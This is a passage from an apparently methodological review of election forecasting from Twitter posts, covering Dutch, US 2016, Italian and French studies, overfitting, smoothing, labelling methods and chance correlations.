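| 2015 | 1.89 | 0.68 | 2,587 | Dropped negative and sarcastic posts, all voting advice, and negative endorsements |

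The baseline for the gains is the labelled posts before filtering, not the full collection. The filters are inconsistent, since those for 2011 and 2015 drop negative posts while the one for 2012 keeps many of them. All three drop posts in which people say they will vote for a party or recommend voting for it. These posts are the clearest evidence of how people intend to vote, so it is hard to see why removing them should improve a forecast.

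Overfitting is the likely explanation. With only eleven vote shares to match, a search through millions of filters will find some that happen to remove the right posts. Suppose no filter has any real effect, but each changes the error at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The best of 1,000 independent filters would then appear to reduce the error by about 0.65 points, almost as much as the largest gain in the table, but its expected gain on the next election would be zero.

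The winning filters show signs of this. Each left barely more than the minimum of 2,500 posts, which suggests that the search was favouring small samples, where chance has more effect. The same pattern appeared when the researchers looked for one filter that would give the lowest average error over the three elections:

| Minimum number of posts left, on average | Posts left by the best filter | Average MAE |
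|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5,690 | 2.40 |
| More than 5,000 | 5,408 | 2.39 |
| More than 4,000 | 4,206 | 2.29 |
| More than 3,000 | 3,205 | 2.25 |
| More than 2,000 | 2,123 | 2.12 |
| More than 1,000 | 1,878 | 2.09 |
| No minimum | 103 | 1.80 |

The most successful filter used 103 posts per election. A random sample of 103 actual voters would typically have an error of about 2 points, so the filter's error of 1.80 must be partly luck. Chance also affected the sample before filtering. In 2015, the 5,031 labelled posts had an error 0.32 points lower than the full collection, nearly half the gain from that year's best filter.

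A filter chosen by common sense avoids most of this problem, because nobody has searched for it. Sanders and van den Bosch tried removing all posts that were sarcastic or negative, or that contained a negative endorsement or negative advice. The error fell from 2.65 to 2.42 in 2011, rose from 1.99 to 2.61 in 2012, and fell from 2.57 to 1.91 in 2015. A forecaster who adopted the filter after 2011 would have increased the 2012 error by 0.62 points, and one who then abandoned it would have missed an improvement of 0.66 points in 2015.

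### The limits of perfect labels

These filters used human labels directly, so classifier errors did not affect them. Sanders and van den Bosch planned to train classifiers on the labels and apply them to all the posts, which would reduce sampling error and make it easier to tell a useful filter from one that helped by chance. But a classifier that matched the annotators perfectly would still remove the same kinds of posts, and so have opposite effects in different elections.

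The annotators' low agreement suggests that the labels could have been better; experts, for example, might have recognised more sarcasm. But even perfect sentiment labels could not be expected to correct GroenLinks's share of mentions in 2012. Lowering it from 8.6% to 2.4% would have required removing about three quarters of the party's posts while keeping everyone else's, and only a fifth of its posts were negative. The excess more likely came from the party's heavy use of social media. As in Germany in 2013, correct labels would not fix an imbalance in who posts.

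Sanders and van den Bosch similarly attributed the small gains to their filters, most of which affected all the parties about equally. The experiment therefore does not rule out a different kind of correction, such as a separate weight for each party learned from earlier elections. Tjong Kim Sang and Bos would have preferred to learn weights this way in 2011, but they had no posts from earlier elections, so they used the polls instead.

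### Posts, newspapers and votes

If mentions measure attention, as the German studies suggested, they should resemble news coverage more than votes. Sanders and van den Bosch (2022) tested this by counting how often eleven parties appeared in posts and in Dutch newspapers during the ten days before each of the five elections. They found 2.2 million posts, excluding retweets and replies, and 58,842 newspaper articles.

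The posts resembled the newspapers slightly more than they resembled the votes. The error was smaller between posts and newspapers than between posts and votes in all five elections, and the correlation was higher in four. But the differences were too small for the researchers to draw a firm conclusion. All the correlations were between 0.67 and 0.95, which is unsurprising because large parties get more posts, articles and votes than small ones.

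The clearer result, which the study was not designed to test, was that newspaper coverage matched the vote better than the posts did in four of the five elections, although there were about 37 times as many posts as articles. The exception was 2012, when the VVD and Labour were competing for first place. Newspapers consistently gave too little space to the PVV and too much to the Christian Democrats, which had been losing support for decades. A forecaster could try to correct for these consistent errors, but the study did not test this or compare the newspapers with polls.

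The comparison also left out DENK (also a form of the Dutch verb "to think") and Forum for Democracy, two newer parties that won seats in 2017 and 2019. Forum came first in the 2019 provincial elections, so the comparison for that year does not show how well posts or newspapers would have predicted the winner.

High correlations cannot show whether users were reacting to the news or journalists to Twitter. Sanders and van den Bosch noted that they would need to study the order in which mentions appeared to find out. It would also help to control for party size by checking whether parties with a larger share of coverage than of votes also have a larger share of posts than of votes. The PVV may be an exception, because newspapers consistently under-reported it, yet it had more posts than any other party on 16 February 2011.

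## United States 2016: a 43-day window and hashtag labels

Donald Trump won the US presidential election of 8 November 2016, although Hillary Clinton received more votes nationally. Joyce and Deng compared posts about the two candidates with national polls over the last 100 days of the campaign, and then over the last 43. Over the shorter window, the correlation between one of Trump's scores and the polls rose to 0.94. A classifier trained on hashtag labels also matched the polls more closely than one trained on hand labels.

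Both results are weaker than they look, because the 43 daily scores overlap so much that they contain only a handful of independent observations, and nobody compared the scores with the vote. Other researchers predicted each state's winner in the same election from posts and did much worse than a forecast that repeated the 2012 result.

### The posts and the scores

Joyce and Deng collected roughly 3.07 million posts containing "Donald Trump" and 4.60 million containing "Hillary Clinton" from 31 July to 7 November. Their program read Twitter's search results, which may have left out some public posts, and the posts did not include locations. The polling average came from the website Pollster, which combined 315 polls from 38 organisations.

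Searching for full names gave Clinton 60% of the mentions. Bovet, Morone and Makse (2018), in *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates*, searched for shorter names such as "trump" and "hillary" from June to election day. They found 98 million posts about Trump and 78 million about Clinton, giving Trump 56%. Users probably wrote Clinton's full name more often than Trump's, so the choice of keywords alone may have determined who led.

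For the word-list method, Joyce and Deng merged the list that O'Connor and colleagues had used with another that included common misspellings. They added some explicit words as negative terms and removed "trump" and "trumpet".

Their Naive Bayes classifier used this formula:

P(label | post) = P(label) × P(word₁ | label) × … × P(wordₙ | label) / P(words)

P(label | post) is the probability that a post is favourable or unfavourable, given the words it contains. Suppose "proud" appears in 4% of the favourable training posts and 1% of the unfavourable ones, while "liar" appears in 1% and 6%. A post containing both words scores 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0002 for favourable and 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.06 = 0.0003 for unfavourable, so the classifier labels it unfavourable, with a probability of 60%. The denominator doesn't affect the choice because it is the same for both labels. P(label) doesn't either, because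 each training set contained equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable posts.

The classifier had no neutral label, so it had to call every news headline favourable or unfavourable, whereas the word list discarded ties.

Joyce and Deng trained the classifier in two ways. For the hand-labelled version, they labelled 500 favourable and 500 unfavourable posts about each candidate. For the other version, they used six campaign hashtags:

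| Hashtags | Label if the post names Clinton | Label if the post names Trump |
|---|---|---|
| #imwithher, #strongertogether, #nevertrump | Favourable | Unfavourable |
| #draintheswamp, #lockherup, #makeamericagreatagain | Unfavourable | Favourable |

This gave them 10,000 training posts for each candidate, possibly including duplicates.

Each day's score was the ratio of favourable to unfavourable posts, much as in O'Connor and colleagues' work. The scores changed with the news. Trump's score fell sharply on 7 October, when a recording of his "locker room" conversation leaked, and Clinton's on 28 October, when the FBI director, James Comey, announced the discovery of new emails in the investigation of Clinton.

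A k-day moving average then smoothed the scores but delayed them by (k − 1) / 2 days, the distance from the middle of the averaged period to its last day. With k = 12, the score for 20 October covers 9 to 20 October and so lags by five and a half days.

### From 100 days to 43

Over the full 100 days, most of the scores correlated with the polls at 0.4 to 0.6. The exception was Clinton's score from the hashtag-trained classifier, which had a negative correlation for every k below 14.

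Joyce and Deng then argued that 100 days is a long time on social media. They assumed that users were quieter in August because it had no debates, and expected a period with more events to provide more posts and more accurate results. They therefore started again from the first debate, on 26 September. The table shows the correlations they reported for the remaining 43 days.

| Labels | Trump | Clinton |
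|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.944 (k = 5) | −0.205 (k = 1) |
| Classifier, hand labels | 0.852 (k = 12) | 0.359 (k = 10) |
| Classifier, hashtag labels | 0.877 (k = 7) | 0.750 (k = 11) |

The highest figure, 94.42% in the original paper, is for Trump's word-list score. Clinton's score, from the same list over the same days, tended to fall when her polling rose, so a forecaster watching both in October would not have known which to trust.

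A shortage of posts probably does not explain the weaker match over 100 days. The collection averaged about 46,000 posts a day about Clinton and 31,000 about Trump. Even on a day with only 5,000 posts about a candidate, random sampling error would rarely move the favourable share by more than 1.5 percentage points.

If support for Trump changed more in October than in August, that may partly explain the higher correlation. A noisy score correlates more strongly with polls that move a lot than with polls that barely move, so the correlation could have risen without any improvement in the score.

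A more serious problem is that Joyce and Deng turned to the 43-day window after the 100-day one had given a weaker result. The first debate is a sensible starting point, but the same argument about busy periods would also have justified starting from the second debate, on 9 October, or the third, on 19 October, which would have given windows of 30 and 20 days. Without results for other start dates, readers can't tell whether 0.94 is typical or the best of several possible results. Jungherr and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of Germany's 2009 election by publishing the error for every start date they tried.

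It would also help to know the correlations for the first 57 days alone. Clinton's hashtag score correlated negatively with the polls over 100 days with an 11-day average, but the correlation was 0.75 over the last 43 days. Either the score moved against the polls before the first debate, or its general level shifted opposite to the polls between the two periods. Either way, a researcher who had tested the method in August and September would have had little reason to trust it in October.

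Joyce and Deng concluded that Twitter was becoming more reliable than in previous work. For comparison, they cited a correlation of 0.44 from O'Connor and colleagues, who had also reported 0.73 for Obama's job approval in 2009. So the earlier research, like the 2016 results, included both strong and weak correlations.

### Choosing the moving average afterwards

The results also depend on k, the number of days averaged. With the same posts, hand labels and dates, Clinton's score had a correlation of −0.49 with no smoothing (k = 1) and 0.36 with a 10-day average (k = 10).

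The moving average may improve the correlation because it delays the Twitter score by several days. Polls take time to conduct and publish, so they may lag behind Twitter. Bovet and colleagues found the closest match when they assumed that Twitter was about 10 days ahead of a polling average. If the delay explains the improvement, delaying the unsmoothed scores by about five days should also improve the correlation, which would be easy to check.

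However, a forecaster has to choose k before knowing which value will work. The best values in the table range from 5 to 12. Joyce and Deng suggested 11 to 14 as a general rule, but Trump's two best scores came from smaller values.

In *A Critical Evaluation of Tracking Public Opinion with Social Media*, Ferg, Conrad and Gagnon-Bartsch (2021) measured how much the choice of smoothing and time shift can raise a correlation by itself. They compared the tone of posts containing "Trump" with the president's approval rating from January 2017 to August 2019, using every moving average from 1 to 45 days and every time shift up to 30 days in either direction. The best of the 2,745 combinations gave a correlation of 0.516, which looks moderately strong.

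Ferg and colleagues then repeated the search for 497 ordinary words and symbols that appeared in their sample of posts every day. Words such as "wanted" and "enough" have no obvious connection with approval of the president, yet about 23 of the 497 (4.6%) correlated with it more strongly than "Trump" did. The best settings for "Trump" were a 45-day average and a 30-day shift, both at the limit of what the researchers allowed, which suggests that the search had not found a natural delay between Twitter and the polls. They concluded that any signal was very weak.

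Joyce and Deng tried fewer settings, since they report no time shifts. But they had 43 days of data instead of 31 months, and chance produces larger correlations in shorter series. A similar test for 2016 would score posts containing unrelated words over the same 43 days, choose the best k for each word, and count how many of the words matched the polls as well as the candidates' names did.

### How many independent days there are

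Each day's 12-day average shares 11 of its 12 days with the next day's average, so the 43 daily values are much less informative than 43 separate measurements. The window fits only three full 12-day blocks without overlap.

Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance*, give a standard formula for the number of independent observations that would be equally informative:

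independent days = n / (1 + 2 × the sum over j of (1 − j/n) × a(j) × b(j))

Here n is the number of days, and a(j) and b(j) are the two series' correlations with their own values j days earlier. If the original daily values are unrelated, a k-day average has a correlation of 1 − j/k with itself j days earlier, which falls to zero when j reaches k. Applying a 12-day average to both series gives 43 / 7.5, or about 5.8 independent days.

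The same paper gives a test for whether a correlation could be due to chance. For two unrelated series, about 95% of correlations should lie between plus and minus

tanh(1.96 / √(independent days − 3))

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. With 43 independent days the limit is 0.30. The next table gives the estimated limits for the 2016 scores, assuming that the polls are as smooth as the Twitter score in each row.

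| Score | k | Reported correlation | Independent days | Limit for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, word list | 5 | 0.94 | 13.0 | 0.55 |
| Trump, hashtag labels | 7 | 0.88 | 9.5 | 0.65 |
| Trump, hand labels | 12 | 0.85 | 5.8 | 0.83 |
| Clinton, hashtag labels | 11 | 0.75 | 6.2 | 0.80 |
| Clinton, hand labels | 10 | 0.36 | 6.8 | 0.76 |

These limits are rough, especially for the longest averages, and probably too low, because opinion carries over from one day to the next even before smoothing, which leaves fewer independent days. The test also assumes that the researchers chose one window and one value of k in advance. Even so, neither of Clinton's positive correlations passes. Trump's word-list score passes easily, so smoothing alone is unlikely to explain it.

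Shared trends are a better candidate. Suppose two series each consist of a straight-line trend plus unrelated noise. The correlation between them is then approximately

± √(share of the first series' variance due to its trend × share of the second's)

If the trend accounts for 90% of the variance in each, the correlation is about 0.9 when both rise or both fall, and about −0.9 when one rises and the other falls. This holds whatever causes the trends. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule showed that unrelated series can have large correlations, which he called "nonsense correlations" (*Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, 2026). His examples included random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. A random walk can drift in one direction for a long time, so two of them often appear related.

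Trump's score and his polling were probably related, since Twitter users and voters were hearing the same news. But if both fell after the recording leaked on 7 October and recovered before the vote, that single episode would account for most of the correlation. This would be consistent with Twitter reflecting a major scandal, but it would provide little evidence of whether the score could detect the smaller changes that polls measure in an ordinary week.

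Conrad and colleagues suggested using comovement, the proportion of periods in which two series move in the same direction, because it depends less on trends. Unrelated series should score about 0.5. For consumer sentiment and posts containing "jobs" in 2008 and 2009, where the correlation had been 0.65, comovement was 0.47 day to day, 0.52 week to week and 0.70 month to month. The monthly figure fell to 0.61 when the researchers started each month on the second day instead of the first.

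For 2016, this test would have only five week-to-week changes to compare, because the 43 days contain six complete weeks. Two unrelated series would have about a 3% chance of moving in the same direction in all five and about a 19% chance of doing so in at least four, so only a match in all five would be even moderately convincing.

### Hashtag labels and hand labels

Over the 43 days, the classifier trained on hashtag labels had a higher correlation than the one trained on hand labels for both candidates. Joyce and Deng concluded that automatic labelling saved work, improved accuracy and removed the bias that people might introduce.

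Hashtag labelling clearly saves work, but it is unclear whether it improves accuracy, because the researchers measured agreement with the polls and not how many posts each version labelled correctly. For Trump, agreement was 0.877 against 0.852, with a different k for each, and that gap is too small to mean much when the series contain fewer than ten independent days. The gap for Clinton was much larger, but the order appears to reverse over 100 days, when the hashtag-trained score was the only one the researchers singled out as negative. Changing the collection window therefore seems to change which labelling method looks better.

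Labelling by hashtag also doesn't remove human bias, since people choose which hashtags to use and decide what they mean. "#nevertrump", for example, was popular with some Republicans who disliked both candidates, but the method counts it as support for Clinton.

For Trump, the word list beat both versions of the classifier, even though it wrongly labelled most posts about him containing "#imwithher" or "#nevertrump" as positive. A post such as "So proud to be voting against Donald Trump #imwithher" contains a positive word but expresses an unfavourable opinion. The classifier recognised most of these posts as unfavourable, as would be expected of a version trained on the same hashtags.

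The score can correlate highly with the polls despite such mistakes. If the error rates are constant, it still rises and falls with the tone of the posts, as the formula for labelling errors showed.

### Why hashtags might have worked better

If the hashtag advantage is real, several differences between the two training sets could explain it. The simplest is size. A word that appears in one of every 500 favourable posts has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 500, but almost no chance of being missing from a sample of 5,000. The larger set therefore gives much better estimates for uncommon words. Duplicates reduce this benefit, because copies of one popular post add no new vocabulary.

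The labels may also measure different things. A hashtag such as "#imwithher" shows whom the user supports, while a person asked whether a post is positive may judge its tone. "Trump is going to win and it terrifies me" and "I'm furious at how the media treats Donald Trump" both have a negative tone, but the first comes from an opponent and the second from a supporter. Polls measure support, so a classifier that separates the two candidates' supporters should match them more closely.

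Bovet and colleagues provide some evidence that labels marking support track polls better than labels marking tone. They trained one classifier on hashtags that marked support and another on emoticons and emojis that marked tone, then counted the users on each side. With a 13-day average, the support classifier's results had a correlation of 0.93 with a New York Times polling average, while the tone classifier's results matched it poorly. The two classifiers were trained on different posts, though, so the meaning of the labels may not be the only cause. The support classifier's correlation also rose to 0.96 with a 21-day average, so it is open to the same objections as the other smoothed correlations.

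Another possible cause is how Joyce and Deng chose posts for hand labelling. They drew them from posts that the word list had already sorted into positive, negative and neutral groups. If most of the favourable examples came from the positive group, they would contain unusually many words from the positive list, and the classifier would learn to reproduce the list's labels. The Clinton results fit this explanation. The word list and the hand-trained classifier both had negative correlations for some averages longer than three days, but the hashtag-trained classifier did not.

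The 20,000 hashtag-labelled training posts came from the same collection that the classifier scored, but they were only about 0.3% of it, so their scores could hardly have affected the result. However, Joyce and Deng don't mention removing the six hashtags before training, whereas Bovet and colleagues removed theirs. If the hashtags stayed in, the classifier would have learned to treat "imwithher" as a very strong clue to a post's label, and its daily score would partly reflect how often people used campaign slogans.

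Because the training posts come from the whole campaign, the classifier also learns words from events that happened after some of the days it scores. A random sample contains more posts from busy days, so the hashtag version may have learned mostly from the debate season. That could explain why it did well for Clinton over the last 43 days but badly over 100 days.

To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers could take 1,000 posts that contain the hashtags, remove the hashtags, and ask people to label each post. They could then train one classifier on the human labels and another on the hashtag labels. Both would learn from the same text, so any difference in their scores would come from the labels. Asking people to judge tone in one round and support in another would show whether what the labels mean matters more than who assigns them.

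If the two classifiers did equally well, the cause would have to be the number or choice of posts. Training on 1,000 and then 10,000 hashtag-labelled posts would show the effect of size, and hand-labelling a random sample would show the effect of the word list's sorting. A separate test for overlap would train the classifier only on posts from before 26 September and score only later ones. Bovet and colleagues ran a test of this kind, training on posts up to 1 September, and their estimates still followed the polls for the rest of the campaign. That makes overlap a less likely explanation for the success of hashtags in general, though it may still have helped in this case.

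All these comparisons would need a fixed collection window and k, and ideally several elections, because the results from one campaign could differ by chance as much as they did for Trump.

### Matching the polls and predicting the vote

Joyce and Deng tested their scores only against polls and didn't convert them into vote shares, so there is no MAE to compare with the errors for Germany, Ireland or the Netherlands. If the polls were wrong about the vote, a score that followed them perfectly would have been wrong too.

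Converting such a score into a vote share would also require polls. Bovet and colleagues had to rescale their Twitter figures to match the polling average. Their formula was approximately

Clinton's poll share = 0.185 × Clinton's share of Twitter users + 41.5 points

The formula therefore converts 60% support among Twitter users into a predicted 52.6% in the polls. Even if Clinton's share on Twitter had gone from 0% to 100%, her predicted share would have risen only from 41.5% to 60%. The level and scale of the prediction came from the polls, and the timing of its changes came from Twitter. The researchers acknowledged that they could not determine each candidate's exact support in the population from Twitter.

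### A test against state results

Hamling and Agrawal, in *Sentiment Analysis of Tweets to Gain Insights into the 2016 US Election*, compared posts with the actual winner in each state. They collected posts from 1 to 8 November, 2.81 million that named only Clinton and 4.04 million that named only Trump. They placed users by the location in their profiles, but the program could not identify a location for about 62% of the posts.

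Their word list gave each word a value between −1 and +1 and reversed the value of a word that followed "not" or "don't". Some hashtags and slogans, such as "#maga" and "stronger together", decided a post's label automatically. They then calculated each candidate's favourability in each state:

favourability = percentage of posts that are positive − percentage that are negative

In Florida, 37.6% of the posts about Clinton were positive and 48.3% were negative, for a favourability of −10.7. For Trump, 44.6% were positive and 40.9% were negative, for a favourability of +3.7, so the method correctly predicted that Trump would win Florida.

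The method predicted the winner correctly in 34 of 51 states (66.7%), counting the District of Columbia as a state. Most of that success came from predicting a Trump victory almost everywhere. It was right in 29 of the 30 states that Trump won but only 5 of the 21 that Clinton won, or 23.8% (the paper's figure of 28.6% is an error). Its predictions would have given Trump 486 of the 538 electoral votes, whereas the state results gave him 306.

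Predicting a Trump win in every state would have been right in 30 states. A baseline that repeats the 2012 results would have been right in 45 places, counting the District of Columbia. *The Predictive Power of Social Media* (2014) reports that Barack Obama won 26 states and the District of Columbia in 2012, while Mitt Romney won 24 states. Trump won all of Romney's states and six of Obama's.

| Forecast for 2016 | Results matched, of 51 |
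|---|---|
| Same winner as in 2012 | 45 |
| Twitter favourability, minus Trump's national lead | 36 |
| Twitter favourability | 34 |
| Trump wins everywhere | 30 |

The posts did contain some information about the state results. Trump's lead in favourability averaged 10.0 points in the states he won and 4.4 in those he lost. Much of the error came from a tilt towards Trump, who led by 7.1 points across all the posts. Subtracting that lead from every state, which treats the national race as even, raises the number of matches to 36. But it can't correct the largest errors. Trump's biggest lead on Twitter was in Hawaii, which Clinton won, and Clinton's biggest was in Alaska, which Trump won.

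Part of the tilt may come from counting posts instead of people. Bovet and colleagues found that on an average day 55% of users supported Clinton and 40% supported Trump, with the rest unclassified. But Trump's supporters posted 3.9 times a day and Clinton's 2.6 times. Multiplying each side's share of users by its posting rate gives Trump's side about 52% of the posts that supported a candidate. Hamling and Agrawal removed posts with identical text, which limits the effect of copied posts but not the influence of people who write many different ones.

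Hamling and Agrawal's adjustments to the word list may have tilted the results further towards Trump. After reading sample posts, they gave negative values to "investigation" and "WikiLeaks", which probably appeared more often in posts about Clinton. The posts were collected only days after Comey's announcement about the emails, when Joyce and Deng saw Clinton's score fall sharply. A window that opened a week or two earlier would have included more posts from before the announcement and might have favoured Trump less. Hamling and Agrawal tested only one window, which included election day, so some posts may have been reactions to the first results.

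## Other tests of human and automatic labels

Joyce and Deng found that hashtag labels matched the 2016 polls better than hand labels did, which conflicts with the German result from 2013. In Germany, the forecast from hand-labelled posts missed the vote by 13.1 points on average, and the forecast from plus-sign hashtags missed by 16.8. The two studies are hard to compare because Joyce and Deng compared daily scores with polls, while the German study compared totals with votes.

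Other researchers have labelled tweets using emoticons, word lists, larger sets of hashtags and language models. Automatic labels often track polls well, but there is little evidence that they measure a candidate's share more accurately than human labels do.

### Emoticons as labels

An emoticon can replace a human label. Posts with a smiling face are labelled positive and those with a sad face negative, and a classifier learns which other words tend to appear with each. Jonathon Read proposed this in 2005 for Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Alec Go and colleagues applied it to Twitter in 2009, and their emoticon-labelled posts, known as Sentiment140, became a widely used training set.

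Marchetti-Bowick and Chambers (2012), in *Learning for Microblogs with Distant Supervision*, compared emoticon labels with a word list by checking which came closer to Barack Obama's job approval. They had 476 million posts on all subjects from June to December 2009. The approval figures came from Gallup's daily poll of 1,500 adults for the same months. The word list followed O'Connor and colleagues' rule, under which a post can be positive, negative, both or neither.

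They also used automatic labels to decide which posts were about politics. A search for "obama" misses posts about Congress and complaints about "Obummercare". They therefore trained a classifier, using posts containing "obama" as examples of political posts and random other posts as examples of everything else. They tested it on 2,000 posts found with a range of political keywords. Its F1 score, which combines the proportion of political posts found with the proportion of finds that are correct, was 0.90, compared with 0.39 for the "obama" search.

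The table shows how closely each day's share of positive posts followed approval, and how closely the share of negative posts followed disapproval.

| Posts used | Word list, approval | Word list, disapproval | Emoticon labels, approval | Emoticon labels, disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containing "obama" | −0.22 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Chosen by the "obama" classifier | −0.65 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
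| All posts on any subject | −0.63 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The emoticon labels did well on both measures once the classifier had chosen the posts, but the two results are probably not independent. If the emoticon classifier labelled every post either positive or negative, the positive share fell whenever the negative share rose. Approval also tends to fall when disapproval rises.

The word list's positive share tended to rise as approval fell, when it should have fallen too. Its negative share also rose, which is possible because a word list leaves many posts neutral and that group can shrink. The ratio of positive to negative posts hides this error because it can still fall with approval. For example, if the positive share rises from 30% to 33% and the negative share from 20% to 25%, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.32. The ratio's correlation with the polls was 0.63 for the word list and 0.64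 for the emoticon labels, so the advantage of emoticons depends on which score the researcher reports.

The last row of the table casts doubt on all the high correlations. When Marchetti-Bowick and Chambers scored every post in the collection, whatever its subject, the emoticon labels matched the polls as well as before. Very few of those posts concerned the president, since only 28 of about 2,000 random posts they read were political.

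The general mood on Twitter and Obama's popularity may have responded to some of the same events, such as news about the economy. Or both series may have drifted in one direction for seven months, which can produce a high correlation by itself.

The results for the "obama" classifier support the same conclusion. It was the only one of five topic classifiers that did worse than a keyword search at finding political posts in a random sample. Yet with emoticon labels it gave the highest correlations of the five, possibly because it included so many everyday posts that weren't about politics.

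Marchetti-Bowick and Chambers recommended that anyone tracking a topic this way also calculate the score for all posts. Joyce and Deng could not have run that check on their 2016 collection, because it contained only posts naming a candidate. The 2009 comparison provides no evidence about hand labels, because nobody labelled the sentiment of the posts by hand.

### Word lists as a substitute for human labels

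A word list can also label the training posts for a classifier. Biswas, Young and Griffith (2022) tried this in *A Comparison of Automatic Labelling Approaches for Sentiment Analysis* with three popular word-list programs, TextBlob, Vader and Afinn. They used 14,885 posts from a 2013 research competition and 28,631 from a 2016 one, all of which already had human labels. They trained neural networks on 80% of each collection and tested them on the rest.

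Their highest accuracy, about 80% on both collections, came from a network trained on Afinn's labels. But Afinn had also labelled the test posts, so the figure shows how well the network learned to imitate Afinn. The researchers then tested the networks against human labels:

| Training labels | Accuracy, 2013 posts | Accuracy, 2016 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 61.6% | 60.5% |
| Afinn | 62.7% | 53.2% |
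| Vader | 57.8% | 48.2% |
| TextBlob | 55.9% | 49.5% |

In the best results from three types of network, Afinn's labels did slightly better than human labels on the 2013 posts and 7 points worse on the 2016 posts. Biswas and colleagues concluded that automatic labelling was a feasible alternative to human labelling, but only the 2013 result supports that.

A forecaster cares more about totals, and the researchers also published the share of posts that each program labelled positive, negative and neutral. The last two columns below give positive posts as a percentage of all non-neutral posts.

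| Labels | Positive, 2013 posts | Positive, 2016 posts | Positive without neutrals, 2013 | Positive without neutrals, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 38.2% | 38.4% | 70.7% | 71.0% |
| TextBlob | 48.7% | 46.3% | 71.3% | 69.6% |
| Vader | 51.6% | 47.1% | 73.9% | 65.8% |
| Afinn | 45.8% | 42.1% | 71.8% | 64.8% |

On average, the programs gave the same label as people to 59% of the 2013 posts and 51% of the 2016 posts. All three labelled too many posts positive and too many negative. Without the neutral posts, their totals were off by only 1 to 6 points, so many of the errors cancelled out, as O'Connor and colleagues had hoped.

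These errors did not cancel out reliably, however. According to the human labels, the balance of positive and negative posts was almost the same in both collections. Afinn's figure was 1 point too high for the 2013 posts and 6 points too low for the 2016 posts. A forecaster relying on Afinn would have seen a 7-point fall in support where human readers saw almost none. A correction learned from the 2013 posts would have lowered the 2016 figure slightly, making it less accurate.

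Per-post accuracy was also a poor predictor of how closely the totals matched those from human labels. Networks trained on Afinn's labels were the most accurate on both collections, but TextBlob's totals were closest to the human totals both times.

### Estimating shares without labelling every post

Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, argue that social scientists usually want to know the proportion of texts in each category and do not need a label for each text. Their method keeps human readers but uses them only for a sample. It has four steps:

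1. People read a sample of posts and record the opinion in each.
2. A program works out how often each combination of words appears in the sample posts expressing each opinion.
3. The program counts how often the same combinations appear in all the posts, which requires no labels.
4. It finds the mix of opinions that would produce those overall frequencies.

The last step relies on a simple identity. For every combination of words,

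frequency in all posts = sum over opinions of (frequency among posts with that opinion × share of posts with that opinion)

Suppose readers find the word "change" in 30% of the sample posts supporting candidate A and 10% of those supporting candidate B. The word appears in 18% of all the posts. If p is A's share of the posts, then 0.18 = 0.30p + 0.10(1 − p), so p is 40%. The program doesn't have to classify individual posts, and most posts supporting A don't contain the word.

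This is the same calculation as the correction for labelling errors described for the United States. The word "change" is a very crude classifier, with a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A real analysis uses many words, and just ten can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations. That gives far more equations than there are opinions, so the program finds the share of each opinion that best fits the equations overall.

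The method uses only the word frequencies within each group of the sample, so the sample doesn't need the same mix of opinions as the full collection. It still works if 70% of the sample posts support A. However, each side must write the same way in the sample as in the rest of the posts. If A's supporters use "change" in 24% of their posts instead of 30%, the word's overall frequency falls to 15.6%, and the method estimates A's support at 28% when the true share is still 40%.

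Estimating shares directly also requires the two sides to write differently. If a word appeared in 12% of A's posts and 10% of B's, an error of 0.4 points in its overall frequency would move the estimate by 20 points. In *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022) name both this problem and changing vocabulary as weaknesses of direct estimation. Vocabulary is likely to change during a campaign, because a debate or scandal can shift it overnight, so the labelled sample should come from the same days as the posts in the forecast.

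### Italy in 2011 and France in 2012

Ceron, Curini and colleagues (2012), in *Every tweet counts?*, used this method to measure the popularity of seven Italian party leaders and to forecast two French elections. They preferred human readers because people can recognise that "what a nice rip-off!" is a complaint, whereas matching the words against a list yields one positive and one negative term. They expected the method to estimate each opinion's share of the posts to within about 3 percentage points.

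For Italy, they compared each leader's share of positive posts, excluding neutral ones, with the percentage of favourable ratings in surveys taken between January and October 2011. They made 43 comparisons, using about 32,000 posts from the weeks before the surveys.

| Leader | Surveys | Survey rating minus Twitter rating, on average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silvio Berlusconi | 7 | 8.7 | 0.93 |
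| Pier Luigi Bersani | 6 | 12.5 | 0.75 |
| Umberto Bossi | 6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Pier Ferdinando Casini | 5 | 13.3 | −0.01 |
| Antonio Di Pietro | 6 | −4.1 | 0.11 |
| Gianfranco Fini | 7 | −2.3 | 0.01 |
| Nichi Vendola | 6 | 10.3 | 0.09 |

Ceron and colleagues reported an average difference of 5.7 points. In that average, Twitter ratings that were too high for some leaders offset ratings that were too low for others. The absolute differences in the table average about 7.5 points.

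They also concluded that the two measures moved together for the most prominent leaders. With so few surveys, only Berlusconi's result is convincing. By the test for chance correlations used for the 2016 scores, two unrelated series would usually have a correlation below 0.75 if each had seven values, or below 0.81 if each had six. Bersani's correlation of 0.75 is within the range expected by chance. The gap between Twitter and the surveys narrowed from about 13 points in January as the number of posts grew and Italians began to expect an early election.

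The French presidential run-off of 6 May 2012 was a test against actual votes. From 244,000 posts written between 27 April and 5 May, Ceron and colleagues estimated that François Hollande would beat Nicolas Sarkozy with 54.9% of the vote. Hollande won with 51.6%, so the forecast had the right winner but overestimated his share by 3.3 points. The last published polls, at 52% to 53.5%, overestimated it by less than 2 points.

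More than a quarter of the posts (66,200) came from 2 May, the day of the televised debate, and two thirds of that day's posts commented on it. The researchers found that Hollande's lead grew after the debate and narrowed on the last day of the campaign. Averaging the eight daily estimates would have reduced the debate's influence. But this might not have changed the forecast much, because Hollande also led on most other days.

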